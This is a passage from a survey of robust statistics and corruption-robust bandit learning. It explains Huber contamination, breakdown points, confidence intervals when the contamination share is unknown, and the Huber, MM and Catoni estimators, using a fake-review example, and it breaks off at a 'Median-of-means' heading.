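# Robust learning when the clean data or reward distribution is unknown

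## The problem and its vocabulary

Robust statistics is the study of methods that still give usable answers when some of the data is wrong. It grew out of work by Peter Huber, John Tukey and Frank Hampel in the 1960s and 1970s, and learning theorists have since asked the same questions about algorithms that choose actions and learn from the rewards. The wrong entries may be accidental, such as a miscounted insect or a faulty sensor reading, or deliberate, such as fake reviews and poisoned training data. Most robust methods need some information about the data, such as how widely the good values spread, how often extreme ones occur, or what fraction of the records somebody altered. Often nobody has that information, and the learner must work from a mix of good and bad records in which no subset is known to be clean.

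A restaurant recommendation website might send each visitor to restaurant A or restaurant B and then receive a report on the meal, but competitors write some of the reports. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) lists this problem among its motivations, along with click fraud. Each restaurant's clean distribution is the distribution its reports would follow if nobody interfered. The site's goal is to find which of the two clean distributions has the higher mean, without any report that is certain to be genuine.

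### How false reports get in

Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. A report comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1−ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the site sees draws from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ. This is called Huber contamination, and ε is the contamination share. Q can be any distribution. Luo and Gao (2024) point out in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that it may resemble the clean distribution, so false reports need not look odd.

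Huber's adversary mixes false reports in with the genuine ones without seeing the data, so it cannot choose which genuine ones disappear. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) consider a stronger adversary, who inspects all n observations and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. In the restaurant example, this adversary would have access to the review database and could replace the warmest genuine reviews of B with hostile ones.

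Seeing the data does not always help an adversary. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares adversaries who see the data with "oblivious" ones, who must choose their false entries beforehand. Estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution to within a distance α takes on the order of d/α² observations against either. But testing whether the mean is zero or at least α away from zero takes more observations against an adversary who sees the data, over a large range of small ε and α. Canonne and colleagues suggest that where such a difference exists, keeping the training data secret is a partial defence.

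### Five per cent of the scores at 100

Suppose A's genuine scores, after rescaling, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone picks 5% of them at random and changes each to 100. The mean of the scores becomes 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is five standard deviations from the true mean.

The median hardly moves. It is now the value m below which half of all scores lie. The false scores all lie far above m, so that half consists entirely of genuine scores, and 0.95 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m. This gives Φ(m) ≈ 0.526 and m ≈ 0.07. Changing the false scores from 100 to a million would raise the mean to 50,000 but leave the median unchanged. An adversary who chose which scores to replace, and moved the lowest 5% up to 100, would shift the median slightly more, to m ≈ 0.13, because then Φ(m) = 0.55.

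Statisticians describe this contrast with the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimator arbitrarily far. It is essentially zero for the mean, which a single large enough value can move any distance, and one half for the median. This protection can reduce precision on clean data. An estimator's efficiency is its precision on clean data relative to the best estimator for that clean model, and the median's efficiency on normal data is only about 64%.

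The remaining error of 0.07 does not shrink as reports accumulate. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the median of the contaminated scores, and that median is 0.07.

### A coin that shows 55% heads

Now suppose each report is yes or no, and 55% of the reports on A are yes. The reports are like tosses of a coin that shows 55% heads. It may be a clean coin with bias 0.55, or a fair coin for which somebody replaced 10% of the tosses with heads, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Both accounts assign the same probability to every possible sequence of tosses, so no number of tosses can distinguish them. Statisticians say that ε is not identifiable. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the same example with a coin that shows 10% heads, which may have a true bias of 0.1 or may never land heads and have 10% false tosses.

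The site needs an upper limit on ε to rank the restaurants. Without one, even a 90-point lead in the reported rates doesn't show which is better. Suppose the site knows that at most 10% of the reports on either restaurant are false. Then A's clean rate lies between (0.55 − 0.10)/0.9 = 0.50, if all the false reports are yes, and 0.55/0.9 ≈ 0.61, if they are all no. If B shows 52%, its clean rate lies between 0.47 and 0.58. The ranges overlap, so the site cannot rank the restaurants, however many reports it collects. If B shows 40%, its range is 0.33 to 0.44, and A is better. By the same algebra, the site can rank any two restaurants from yes-or-no reports only if the lead in the reported rates exceeds the upper limit on ε.

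Normal data have the same weakness in a milder form. Diakonikolas and Kane note that when two normal distributions have means a distance of order ε apart, an adversary can choose a noise distribution for each so that the two mixtures are identical. No estimator can then tell which mean is the true one, even from infinitely many observations. Estimators therefore cannot be guaranteed to converge to the true mean when ε is fixed, which is why *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of progress and open problems, describes Huber's model as rather pessimistic.

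Knowing the clean distribution can make it possible to estimate ε. In the example with scores at 100, anyone who knows that genuine scores are standard normal can count the false ones. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) develops this into a method whose estimate of ε is close to the true value when the outliers fall mostly where the clean model puts little probability. The coin example has no such region, because honest tosses produce many heads and many tails, but a coin that almost always lands on the same side would have one. Cho and colleagues show that if every report on A is no, a statistician who knows only that ε is below one half can conclude that A's clean rate is very close to zero.

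### Choosing again and again

The site does not choose once. It chooses for every visitor, and it receives a report only on the restaurant it chose. Learning theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. There are K options, or arms (here K = 2), and T rounds; T is the horizon. An arm's gap is how far its clean mean falls below that of the best arm. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the arm with the best clean mean. With μ* for the best clean mean and μ(a) for the clean mean of arm a, it is

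R_T = T·μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a₁, …, a_T are the arms chosen in the successive rounds.

Suppose the unflattering account of restaurant A is right, so that it pleases 50% of its diners and false praise raises the reported figure to 55%. Suppose also that restaurant B pleases 52% and has accurate reports. A's gap is then 0.02. A site that trusts the reports and sends 10,000 visitors to A ends up with about 200 fewer satisfied diners than if it had sent them to B, but the reported figures show no loss. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) therefore measures regret on the clean rewards. It also does so because, if the false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the reported rewards may have no finite mean, which would make regret measured on them meaningless.

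For bandits, many authors replace the share ε by a total. Lykouris and colleagues let rewards lie between 0 and 1, take in each round the largest change that the adversary makes to any arm's reward, and add these changes up over the whole run. The corruption budget C is the limit on that sum. Their own regret is counted on the altered rewards, but since the alterations to any arm add up to at most C, the two ways of counting differ by no more than 2C, apart from random noise. (Some authors use C for the number of corrupted rounds instead, which for rewards between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the sum.)

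A budget accounts for the timing of corruption, which a share leaves out. If 5% of reports are false over 10,000 rounds, C is at most about 500. Under Huber contamination those alterations are scattered through the run, but an adversary with the same budget may use all of it in the first week, when a bandit algorithm is easiest to mislead. A standard elimination algorithm tries every arm for a while, then drops those that look worse. Lykouris and colleagues point out that altering on the order of log T early rewards is enough to make it drop the best arm, which it never tries again. Their adversary knows the learner's probability of choosing each arm but not which arm it will draw. In other models, such as that of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), the adversary sees the choice first.

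### Four kinds of missing knowledge

A learner without certified clean data may not know one or more of four things: the scale of the clean distribution, its tail or shape, the share ε, and the budget C. These are easy to confuse, and a guarantee that doesn't require knowing one of them usually requires knowing another.

Whether a value looks implausible depends on the scale of the clean data. If genuine scores vary by a point or two, a filter can drop a score of 100, but if they vary by fifty, a score of 100 is ordinary. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from rewards how to act over many steps. The paper first builds a cut-off for implausible reward estimates from known bounds on the mean and variance of the clean rewards. It then replaces those bounds with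 a quantity that grows over time and eventually exceeds any fixed scale. The second version is distribution-agnostic, meaning that the user supplies no scale, tail or moment parameters of the clean distribution. The user must still supply ε or an upper limit for it.

The tail is harder to judge than the scale, because the rare large values that define it look just like corruption. Basu and colleagues give the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments against varroa mites by counting dead mites by hand. If the weekly count followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, a mean of 100 would imply a standard deviation of 10. Published counts for one treatment have a standard deviation above 200. Either the true numbers vary widely or somebody miscounted, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

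Diakonikolas and Kane give the smallest achievable error under three assumptions about a clean distribution with standard deviation 1. The error is of order ε if the distribution is normal, ε√log(1/ε) if we know only that its tails are no heavier than a normal's, and √ε if we know only that its variance is bounded. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, these are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.22. With no assumption, estimating the mean can be impossible. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a distribution in which exactly one value has positive probability, equal to ε, and that value is the mean. On clean data, the mean is easy to find because it is the first value to appear twice. But an adversary who may replace a share ε of the sample can delete every copy of that value, which removes all information about the mean.

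Not knowing ε does much less harm to the estimate itself. Computing a median does not require ε, and for normal data Luo and Gao give its error as order 1/√n + ε, the best possible rate. The error is smaller when the contamination is lighter, even though the user never specifies ε. Methods with this property are called adaptive. The user still cannot tell how large the error is, because the formula for it contains ε.

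A bandit learner that knows C can set its safety margins to allow for C units of tampering, and keep trying an arm until that much tampering could no longer explain the arm's poor results. If the site doesn't know C, it has to guess. If it guesses too low, a burst of fake reviews can eliminate the better restaurant. A guess that is too high keeps sending visitors to the worse restaurant long after there is enough evidence to rule it out.

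### What "price" means

The value of a piece of knowledge is the gap between the best guarantee with it and the best guarantee without it. Establishing that gap requires a proof that no method without the knowledge can do better. Two published bounds may differ only because the algorithm without the knowledge is a poor one. For example, the guarantee of Lykouris and colleagues is worse by a logarithmic factor when the corruption level C is unknown, but their lower bound does not show that this loss is necessary.

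The same missing knowledge can have little effect on one measure of performance and severely worsen another. For normal data, not knowing ε causes essentially no increase in estimation error. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, note that the best error for a d-dimensional mean is of order √(d/n) + ε and that fast algorithms reach it without using ε as an input.

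Confidence intervals must be much wider when ε is unknown. An interval has 95% coverage if it contains the true value with probability 95%. Luo and Gao show that the shortest such interval for a normal mean has width of order 1/√n + ε when ε is known. When ε is unknown, the width is of order 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε), even if the statistician may assume that ε is at most 5%. The problem can be even worse for yes-or-no data. A site that knew A's reports were clean could narrow its interval around 0.55 indefinitely, but a site that must allow for 10% false reports has to include everything from 0.50 to 0.61.

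The same loss can also be measured in sample size. Suppose the data are clean and a statistician wants an interval of width 0.25. Ignoring constants, a statistician who knows the data are clean needs 16 observations (from 1/√n = 0.25), while one who does not know this needs e¹⁶, or about nine million (from 1/√log n = 0.25).

Not knowing the corruption level C can cause a modest but unavoidable increase in regret. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price to each buyer and learns only whether the buyer accepted, with some of the answers false. In the simplest version, where every buyer values the product equally, a seller who knows C can hold regret to order C + log T. The paper proves that a seller who does not know C cannot keep the part of the regret unrelated to corruption below order log² T, if the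 guarantee is to hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T for every C. At T = 10,000, log T is about 9 and log² T is about 85.

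## 1956–1987: limits on estimating a mean, and the efficiency paid for protection

Even when no observation is corrupted, a statistician who knows only that the clean distribution has a mean cannot put useful error bars on that mean. Bahadur and Savage proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a text on inference without distributional assumptions, credits them with the basic negative result for the mean of unbounded data.

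### A rare value that the sample misses

The theorem concerns the class of distributions that the statistician regards as possible. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2025) lists its three conditions: every distribution in the class has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class, and a mixture of any two members is also a member. Suppose a procedure computes a set of values from the data, and this set contains the true mean with probability at least 95% whichever member produced the data. Then the set also contains any other number with probability at least 95%.

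A rare, enormous value can greatly change a distribution's mean without appearing in a sample. Suppose F is a distribution with mean 0 and values between −1 and 1, and G is the same except that each draw has a 10⁻⁶ probability of being replaced by 10⁹. The mean of G is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000. But with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, a sample of 1,000 observations from G contains no replaced values and is then a sample from F.

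A valid interval must contain 1,000 in at least 95% of samples from G. Only 0.1% of those samples include the rare value, so the interval must also contain 1,000 in at least 94.9% of samples from F, although F has mean 0 and never produces anything above 1. If we make the rare value ten times rarer and ten times larger, the mean of G stays at 1,000 and the 94.9% bound rises toward 95%. The same argument works for any other mean, such as −1,000 or a trillion. An interval that contains m with probability 95% and −m with probability 95% must contain both, and everything between them, with probability at least 90%. Since this holds for every m, the interval must be the entire real line in at least 90% of samples from F. More data doesn't help, because for any sample size a value can be rare enough that almost all samples miss it.

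Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, works through the corollaries. If the interval is certain to have a finite lower end under even one distribution in the class, its worst-case coverage over the class is zero. This holds even if the statistician collects observations one at a time and decides after each whether to continue. For point estimates, no bound computed from the data has a guaranteed positive probability of exceeding the estimator's expected error.

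None of this requires heavy tails. F and G are both bounded, and the three conditions hold for the class of all bounded distributions, as long as the statistician doesn't know the bound. They also hold for the class of distributions with finite variance. Student's t interval (the sample mean plus or minus about two standard errors) has 95% coverage in the limit for any distribution with finite variance, but the sample size at which that limit becomes a good approximation depends on the distribution. Suppose a variable equals −1 with probability 0.9999 and 9,999 with probability 0.0001, so that its mean is 0. About 90% of samples of size 1,000 consist entirely of −1s. The t interval is then the single point −1, which misses the mean, so its coverage is at most 10%. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) uses distributions of this kind to prove that finite variance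 alone does not permit error bars that adapt to an unknown variance.

G also has the form of Huber contamination with a share of 10⁻⁶. The mean to estimate is 0 if the value 10⁹ is a typing error, and 1,000 if it is a genuine insurance claim. As with the beekeeper's mite counts, the data alone don't show which it is, so the statistician needs outside knowledge.

### How much outside knowledge is enough

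A known range is enough to allow a valid confidence interval for the mean. Jain and colleagues point out that it violates the second condition, because a distribution confined to a fixed interval cannot have a mean outside it. For n independent values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of the sample mean ± √(log 40/(2n)), which is ±0.043 for 1,000 observations. A website that collects ratings on a fixed scale can use this interval. But the width is proportional to the range, so if the values are only known to lie between 0 and 10⁹, the same number of observations gives ±43 million.

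A known lower limit gives half an interval. If the data cannot be negative, a rare enormous value can only raise the mean, so a lower confidence bound is possible and a useful upper one is not. Suppose ten observations all equal 2. If the true mean were at most 1, at most half of all values could be 2 or more, and ten in a row would have probability at most 1/1,024. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that a general version of this calculation is valid at every sample size. To test whether the mean is at most 1, their statistic takes the smallest value, over t between 0 and 1, of

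∏ 1/(1 − t + t·xᵢ),

and treats it as a p-value. For ten observations of 2 the minimum is at t = 1 and equals 1/1,024. Dividing the data by c tests whether the mean is at most c, and the test rejects at the 5% level for every c up to about 1.48. That is the lower bound, and it required no variance, tail or upper limit.

### What the median gives and what it concedes

A confidence interval for the median requires no such knowledge. If the distribution is continuous, each observation falls below the median with probability one half, whatever the distribution's shape, so the number of observations below it has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) gives the resulting rule that if the number of heads lies between r and n − r with probability at least 95%, the interval from the r-th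 smallest to the r-th largest observation contains the median with at least that probability. For n = 100, r is 40, the interval runs from the 40th to the 61st smallest observation, and the coverage is 96.5%. Replacing F by G hardly matters here, because the median of G is the point below which 50.00005% of F lies.

*Nonparametric theory scale and location parameters* argues that a reasonable definition of location for all continuous distributions has to be a percentile, and shows that confidence bounds for percentiles are based on order statistics (the sorted observations). So anyone who wants a valid interval without assuming the distribution's shape has little choice about what to estimate.

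The rule guarantees coverage but does not limit the interval's width. *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* (2025) gives an example in which the median is almost impossible to locate. The example starts with a distribution that is symmetric about 0 and has no probability between −1 and 1, then mixes in a tiny share η of a normal distribution centred at some μ in that gap. The median of the mixture is exactly μ. With η = 10⁻⁶, 99.9% of samples of 1,000 contain no draw from the normal part, so they carry no information about μ. The order-statistic interval is still valid, but in about 95% of samples it spans the whole gap. *Distribution free M-estimation* (2025) proves negative results that also cover the median.

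A guarantee on the sample median's error requires enough probability near the true median. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) measures this with γ(δ), the smaller of the probabilities of falling within δ above the median and within δ below it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution is likely to be from the true one, then implies that the median of n observations errs by more than δ with probability at most 2·exp(−2nγ(δ)²). This holds even if the distribution has no finite mean or variance. For a standard normal distribution, γ(0.1) is about 0.04, so about 1,160 observations are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with probability 95%.

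The larger drawback is that the median generally differs from the mean unless the clean distribution is symmetric. If 99% of policyholders claim nothing and 1% claim 100,000, the median claim is 0 and the mean is 1,000, so an insurer who charged the median would collect nothing and be unable to pay the claims. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, makes the same point about farm and factory output, where most of the variation is real and the mean yield is what matters. Regret in a bandit problem is also defined in terms of means.

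Contamination weakens the coin-toss argument too. If at most 5% of reports are false, the probability that a report falls below the clean median can be anything from 47.5% to 52.5%. With 1,000 reports, the interval must extend about 25 ranks further on each side, and the statistician needs an upper limit on ε to calculate that extension.

### Protection as insurance

When data are close to normal, the mean and the median estimate the same thing, so the choice between them depends on precision. In 1960, John Tukey showed that a little contamination can change which one is more precise. In his model, most observations come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a share ε comes from a normal distribution with the same mean but standard deviation 3. This contamination is hard to see because about two thirds of the observations from the wider distribution lie within three of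 the narrower distribution's standard deviations from the mean.

Tukey's best-known comparison concerns estimates of spread. On clean normal data, the average absolute deviation from the mean is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. Two wide observations in a thousand are enough to reverse the order, and at ε = 5% the average absolute deviation is twice as efficient. For estimates of the centre the change is slower. In large samples the variance of the mean is (1 + 8ε)/n, or 1.40/n at 5%, against 1.68/n for the median, and the median catches up only at about 10%. But an estimator between the two, which averages the central observations and limits the pull of the rest, overtakes the mean at slightly under 1% contamination. At 5% its variance is 1.17/n. (These figures are for Huber's estimator with its usual setting, described below.)

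Anscombe compared rules for rejecting outliers to a householder's fire insurance. Astronomers and chemists had used such rules for a century and had justified them as if they were significance tests. Anscombe argued that a chemist who routinely applies a rule already believes that blunders occur and only wants to limit the damage. The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when all the data are normal and no reading is spurious. The protection is the reduction in mean squared error when some readings are spurious. Estimating the frequency of blunders, ε, requires a great many readings, but Anscombe's approach does not need it, just as a householder doesn't worry much about the exact frequency of fires if the premium is moderate and the cover is good.

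He analysed a rule that discards any reading more than C standard deviations from the average. With a large sample and a known standard deviation, a premium of 2%, meaning a 2% increase in variance when all the readings are good, allows C = 3.14. The rule then discards about 17 good readings in 10,000 and misses a single blunder of 5.1 standard deviations only about one time in fifty. A premium of 1% gives a cut-off of 3.37. The astronomer Wright had recommended the same value in 1884, arguing that it would do little damage.

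For the same premium, the rule gives much less protection when the standard deviation is unknown and the sample is small. Chemists, for example, often measured a quantity three times. With three readings and a premium of 2%, the rule can reject an extreme reading only if it is at least 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other extreme is. It then has about an even chance of catching a blunder of 79 standard deviations. Anscombe called the rule "utterly useless and absurd" for practical purposes, and conjectured that such rules have little power whenever the estimate of spread has fewer than about 30 degrees of freedom (roughly, spare observations).

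Large samples have a different problem if the cut-off depends on the ordinary standard deviation. Suppose 10% of the observations are false and all equal the same very large value B. The mean moves to 0.1B and the standard deviation grows to about 0.3B, so each false value lies 0.9B from the mean, or just under three standard deviations. A cut-off at 3.14 standard deviations removes none of them, however large B is. Anscombe's analysis assumed that blunders are independent of one another, so it did not cover an adversary who coordinates them.

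### Huber's worst case

Huber's 1964 paper treated the choice of estimator as a game. The statistician chooses an estimator, and an opponent chooses a distribution of the form (1−ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution shifted to an unknown centre and H is any distribution symmetric about the same centre. The statistician wants the smallest possible large-sample variance in the worst case. (The sample mean does very badly in this game, since H can have infinite variance.)

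The solution is an estimate T that satisfies

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ(u) = u if |u| ≤ k, ψ(u) = k if u > k, and ψ(u) = −k if u < −k.

Without the clipping, this equation would define the sample mean. Clipping keeps a score of 100 from moving the estimate more than a score k above the estimate would. The estimate approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks to zero.

Huber proved optimality by finding the opponent's best choice, a distribution that is normal within k of the centre and has exponentially decreasing tails beyond. For this distribution the clipped estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, so no other estimator has a smaller large-sample variance. Against every other distribution that the opponent may choose, the variance of the clipped estimate is no larger. Neither side can therefore improve by changing its choice. The cut-off depends on ε through

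2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1−ε),

where φ is the standard normal density. Huber tabulated the solutions, four of which appear below together with Anscombe's premium for each.

| Assumed ε | k | Worst-case variance × n | Premium on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 4.7% |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 8.1% |
| 20% | 0.86 | 2.05 | 13.9% |

The statistician has to guess ε to choose k, but a wrong guess raises the worst-case variance only slightly. If the statistician assumes 5% and the true share is 20%, the worst-case variance is 2.18/n, compared with 2.05/n for the right k. If the true share is 1%, the figures are 1.09/n and 1.07/n. The other way to choose k is to ignore ε and fix the loss of efficiency on normal data, as Anscombe did. The common default of k = 1.345 comes from accepting 95% efficiency on normal data, and is also optimal for a contamination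 share of about 5.8%.

The cut-off is in units of the clean standard deviation, which the statistician seldom knows. The ordinary standard deviation is unsuitable, for the reason just given. A common substitute is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the observations from their median, multiplied by 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation on normal data. Huber also proposed estimating centre and scale together, a method known as Proposal 2. *On Some Robust Estimates of Location* (Bickel, 1965) compared it with the mean and other estimators over all symmetric densities, to see whether the good results depended on normality.

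Symmetry is the more serious assumption. It makes the false values cancel on average, so contamination affects only the variance. Fake reviews usually all shift the average in the same direction, which adds a bias. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar's *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* later extended Huber's approach to asymmetric contamination by minimising a combination of variance and bias.

### Efficiency against breakdown

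The next table compares the classical estimators. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the observations at each end and averages the rest. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator takes the average of every pair of observations and then the median of those averages. Its breakdown point is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, because at that share half of all pairs include a false value. The last column gives the bias in a large sample when 5% of the observations lie far to the right and the clean data are standard normal. For Huber's estimator, this bias is calculated with a known scale, and the breakdown point in the table applies when the scale is known or based on the median absolute deviation.

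| Estimator | Efficiency on normal data | Breakdown point | Bias from 5% false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 0 | unlimited |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 95% | 29% | 0.096 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 95% | 50% | 0.086 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 94% | 10% | 0.089 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% at each end | 84% | 25% | 0.072 |
| Median | 64% | 50% | 0.066 |

Huber's estimator has the breakdown point of the median and nearly the efficiency of the mean, so a high breakdown point requires giving up far less efficiency than comparing the mean with the median suggests. The median is less efficient than Huber's estimator, but under this contamination its bias is smaller, 0.066 compared with 0.086. Because bias does not shrink with n as random error does, the median has the smaller mean squared error once there are more than about 160 observations.

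No estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. Loh gives the proof in lecture notes on robust statistics, using the earlier point that contamination can make normal distributions with different means indistinguishable. If two such distributions have centres 2b apart, any estimator must be wrong by at least b for one of them. With ε = 5%, the largest b for which contamination can make them indistinguishable is 0.066 standard deviations, which equals the median's worst-case bias.

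### Full efficiency without knowing the shape

Under some assumptions, even a 5% loss of efficiency is avoidable in large samples. In 1956, Charles Stein argued that a statistician who knows only that a density is symmetric should be able to estimate its centre as precisely, in the limit, as one who knows its exact shape. Moving the centre raises the density on one side and lowers it on the other, whereas changing the shape while keeping the symmetry affects both sides equally. To a first approximation, an error about the shape therefore does not cause an error in the estimated centre.

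Rudolf Beran in 1974 and Charles Stone in 1975 constructed estimators with this property. Stone's starts with a rough estimate of the centre. It then estimates the density from the observations' distances to that centre, using the symmetry to combine the two sides, and corrects the centre with one maximum-likelihood step that treats the estimated density as the true one. As the sample grows, and without the user having to specify the distribution, the estimator becomes as precise as the mean on normal data and as precise as the median on double-exponential data, where the median is twice as efficient as the mean.

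If the contamination is symmetric about the same centre as the clean distribution, the mixture also has a symmetric density. The adaptive estimators then estimate the centre with the best possible precision for that mixture, without knowledge of ε, the scale or the clean shape. They require only independent observations, symmetry and finite Fisher information, which measures how sharply the density responds to a shift of its centre. One-sided contamination breaks the symmetry, so the guarantee no longer applies to the clean centre.

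The theory also gives no sample size at which an estimator reaches this efficiency. Suppose a standard normal distribution has a share of 10⁻⁶ of its probability moved into a very narrow normal spike at the centre, with standard deviation 10⁻⁹. An estimator that knew the shape could in the limit have a standard error of about 10⁻⁶/√n, because any two observations that nearly coincide reveal the centre. With 1,000 observations that would be 3 × 10⁻⁸. But 99.9% of such samples contain nothing from the spike, and the real standard error is about 0.03. The spike becomes detectable only after a few million observations. This is the rare-event argument that Bahadur and Savage used for coverage, applied here to precision.

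Another approach is to assume a known shape for the distribution and design estimators that are robust to small departures from it. Beran (1977) found that an estimator can be fully efficient at an assumed density and also robust near it, if nearness is measured by the Hellinger metric. The squared Hellinger distance between densities f and g is ∫(√f − √g)². In a companion paper that year, Beran applied the idea to parametric models in general. The method smooths the data into an estimated density, then picks the density in the model closest to it in Hellinger distance.

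Minimising this distance is the same as maximising the overlap ∫√(f·g). If a share ε of the data lies where the model has almost no probability, the overlap is multiplied by √(1−ε) for every candidate centre near the truth, so the best candidate does not change. Far outliers therefore cause almost no bias, and the method loses no efficiency on clean data in the limit. False values that fall among genuine ones still shift the estimate, and by the argument in Loh's notes some of that bias is unavoidable. The method also requires the correct parametric family and enough data to estimate a density, and density estimation quickly becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows.

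Víctor Yohai's MM-estimators of 1987 combined a high breakdown point with high efficiency in regression, which predicts one variable from others. The first stage fits the coefficients with a method that tolerates nearly 50% contamination but is inefficient, and estimates the scale of the errors from that fit. The second stage holds the scale fixed and refines the coefficients with a smoother rule that weights each observation according to its residual, with zero weight beyond a cut-off. Because the second stage starts from the first fit, it keeps that fit's breakdown point. With the common bisquare weights, a cut-off of 4.685 times the error scale gives 95% efficiency when the errors are normal.

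The user doesn't have to supply ε or the scale, but the efficiency figure assumes normal errors and many observations per coefficient. When there are few observations per coefficient, the first stage tends to underestimate the scale, and the second then discards too much good data. Raising the efficiency also increases exposure to moderate outliers. An observation three error scales from the fit keeps about 35% of its weight at a cut-off of 4.685, compared with about 6% at 3.44, the cut-off that gives 85% efficiency.

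## 2012–2026: estimating a mean when its variance is unknown

Huber's estimator works well when the clean distribution is roughly symmetric. But an insurer whose rare large claims are genuine needs the mean of a very skewed distribution, and clipping at 1.345 standard deviations would make the estimate far too low. Catoni's *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010, published in a journal in 2012) studied this problem for data with no false values. He assumed only that the clean distribution has a finite variance σ², and asked how small an error a statistician can guarantee with high probability.

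### Where the sample mean fails

No estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than the sample mean, but the sample mean occasionally makes very large errors. Let δ be the probability that the error exceeds a stated bound, so that δ = 0.01 means 99% confidence. With n normal observations of standard deviation σ, the sample mean errs by at most about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n). For other distributions, the general guarantee comes from Chebyshev's inequality. A random quantity lies more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². The sample mean has standard deviation σ/√n, so its error is at most σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

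Some distributions come very close to this limit. Suppose n = 10,000 and each observation has a one-in-a-million chance of being +1,000σ or −1,000σ and is otherwise 0. About 1% of samples contain such a value, and it moves the sample mean by 0.1σ. With normal data, the error stays within 0.026σ in 99% of samples. If the error may exceed the bound in only one sample in a million, the bound is 0.049σ for normal data and 10σ for the worst distribution.

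Such high confidence matters when a procedure compares many estimates. Catoni's example is a statistician who picks 10 parameters out of 100, which can be done in 1.7 × 10¹³ ways. For all the estimates to be accurate at once with 95% probability, each may fail with probability at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. With 10,000 observations, the sample mean's guaranteed error is then about 190,000σ, compared with 0.08σ on normal data.

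Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, call an estimator sub-Gaussian if its error is at most

L·σ·√((1 + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the constant L is the same for every distribution considered. The failure probability now enters through its logarithm, as it does for normal data. No estimator can have L below √2 for very small δ if the distributions considered include the normal ones.

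### Catoni's estimator and the variance it needs

Catoni's estimate θ solves an equation of the same form as Huber's,

Σ ψ(a(xᵢ − θ)) = 0,

where ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for positive u and ψ(u) = −log(1 − u + u²/2) for negative u. Near zero ψ(u) is close to u, so ordinary observations count as they would in the sample mean. Large ones count only through their logarithm.

The proof uses the fact that exp(ψ(u)) is never more than 1 + u + u²/2. Its average therefore depends only on the mean and variance of the data, and the exponential inequalities that normally require light tails apply to the sum. They limit the error to about

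aσ²/2 + log(2/δ)/(na).

Increasing a dampens extreme values more, which lowers the second term and raises the first. The best choice is a = √(2 log(2/δ)/n)/σ, which requires knowing the variance. With that choice the error is at most about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n), or 0.033σ for n = 10,000 at 99% confidence. If the statistician's guess for σ is ten times too large or too small, the bound is about five times as large.

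At these settings, the dampening becomes strong only at around 1/a, or 31 standard deviations. Catoni remarks that this is much higher than anyone would advise for contaminated normal data, but his aim is to estimate the mean itself. The level at which dampening begins therefore rises with the sample size, so that genuine large values keep their influence.

Catoni also adapted the estimator to an unknown variance using Lepski's method. The statistician lists many possible upper bounds for the variance and computes a confidence interval for each. The estimate is the middle of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. If σ lies between 1/100 and 100 times a reference value, 191 bounds are enough, and the error for n = 10,000 is at most 0.097σ at 99% confidence. The method roughly doubles the error bound, and making the guarantee cover the whole list increases it further. The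 statistician cannot compute this bound from the data because it depends on the true σ.

### Median-of-means

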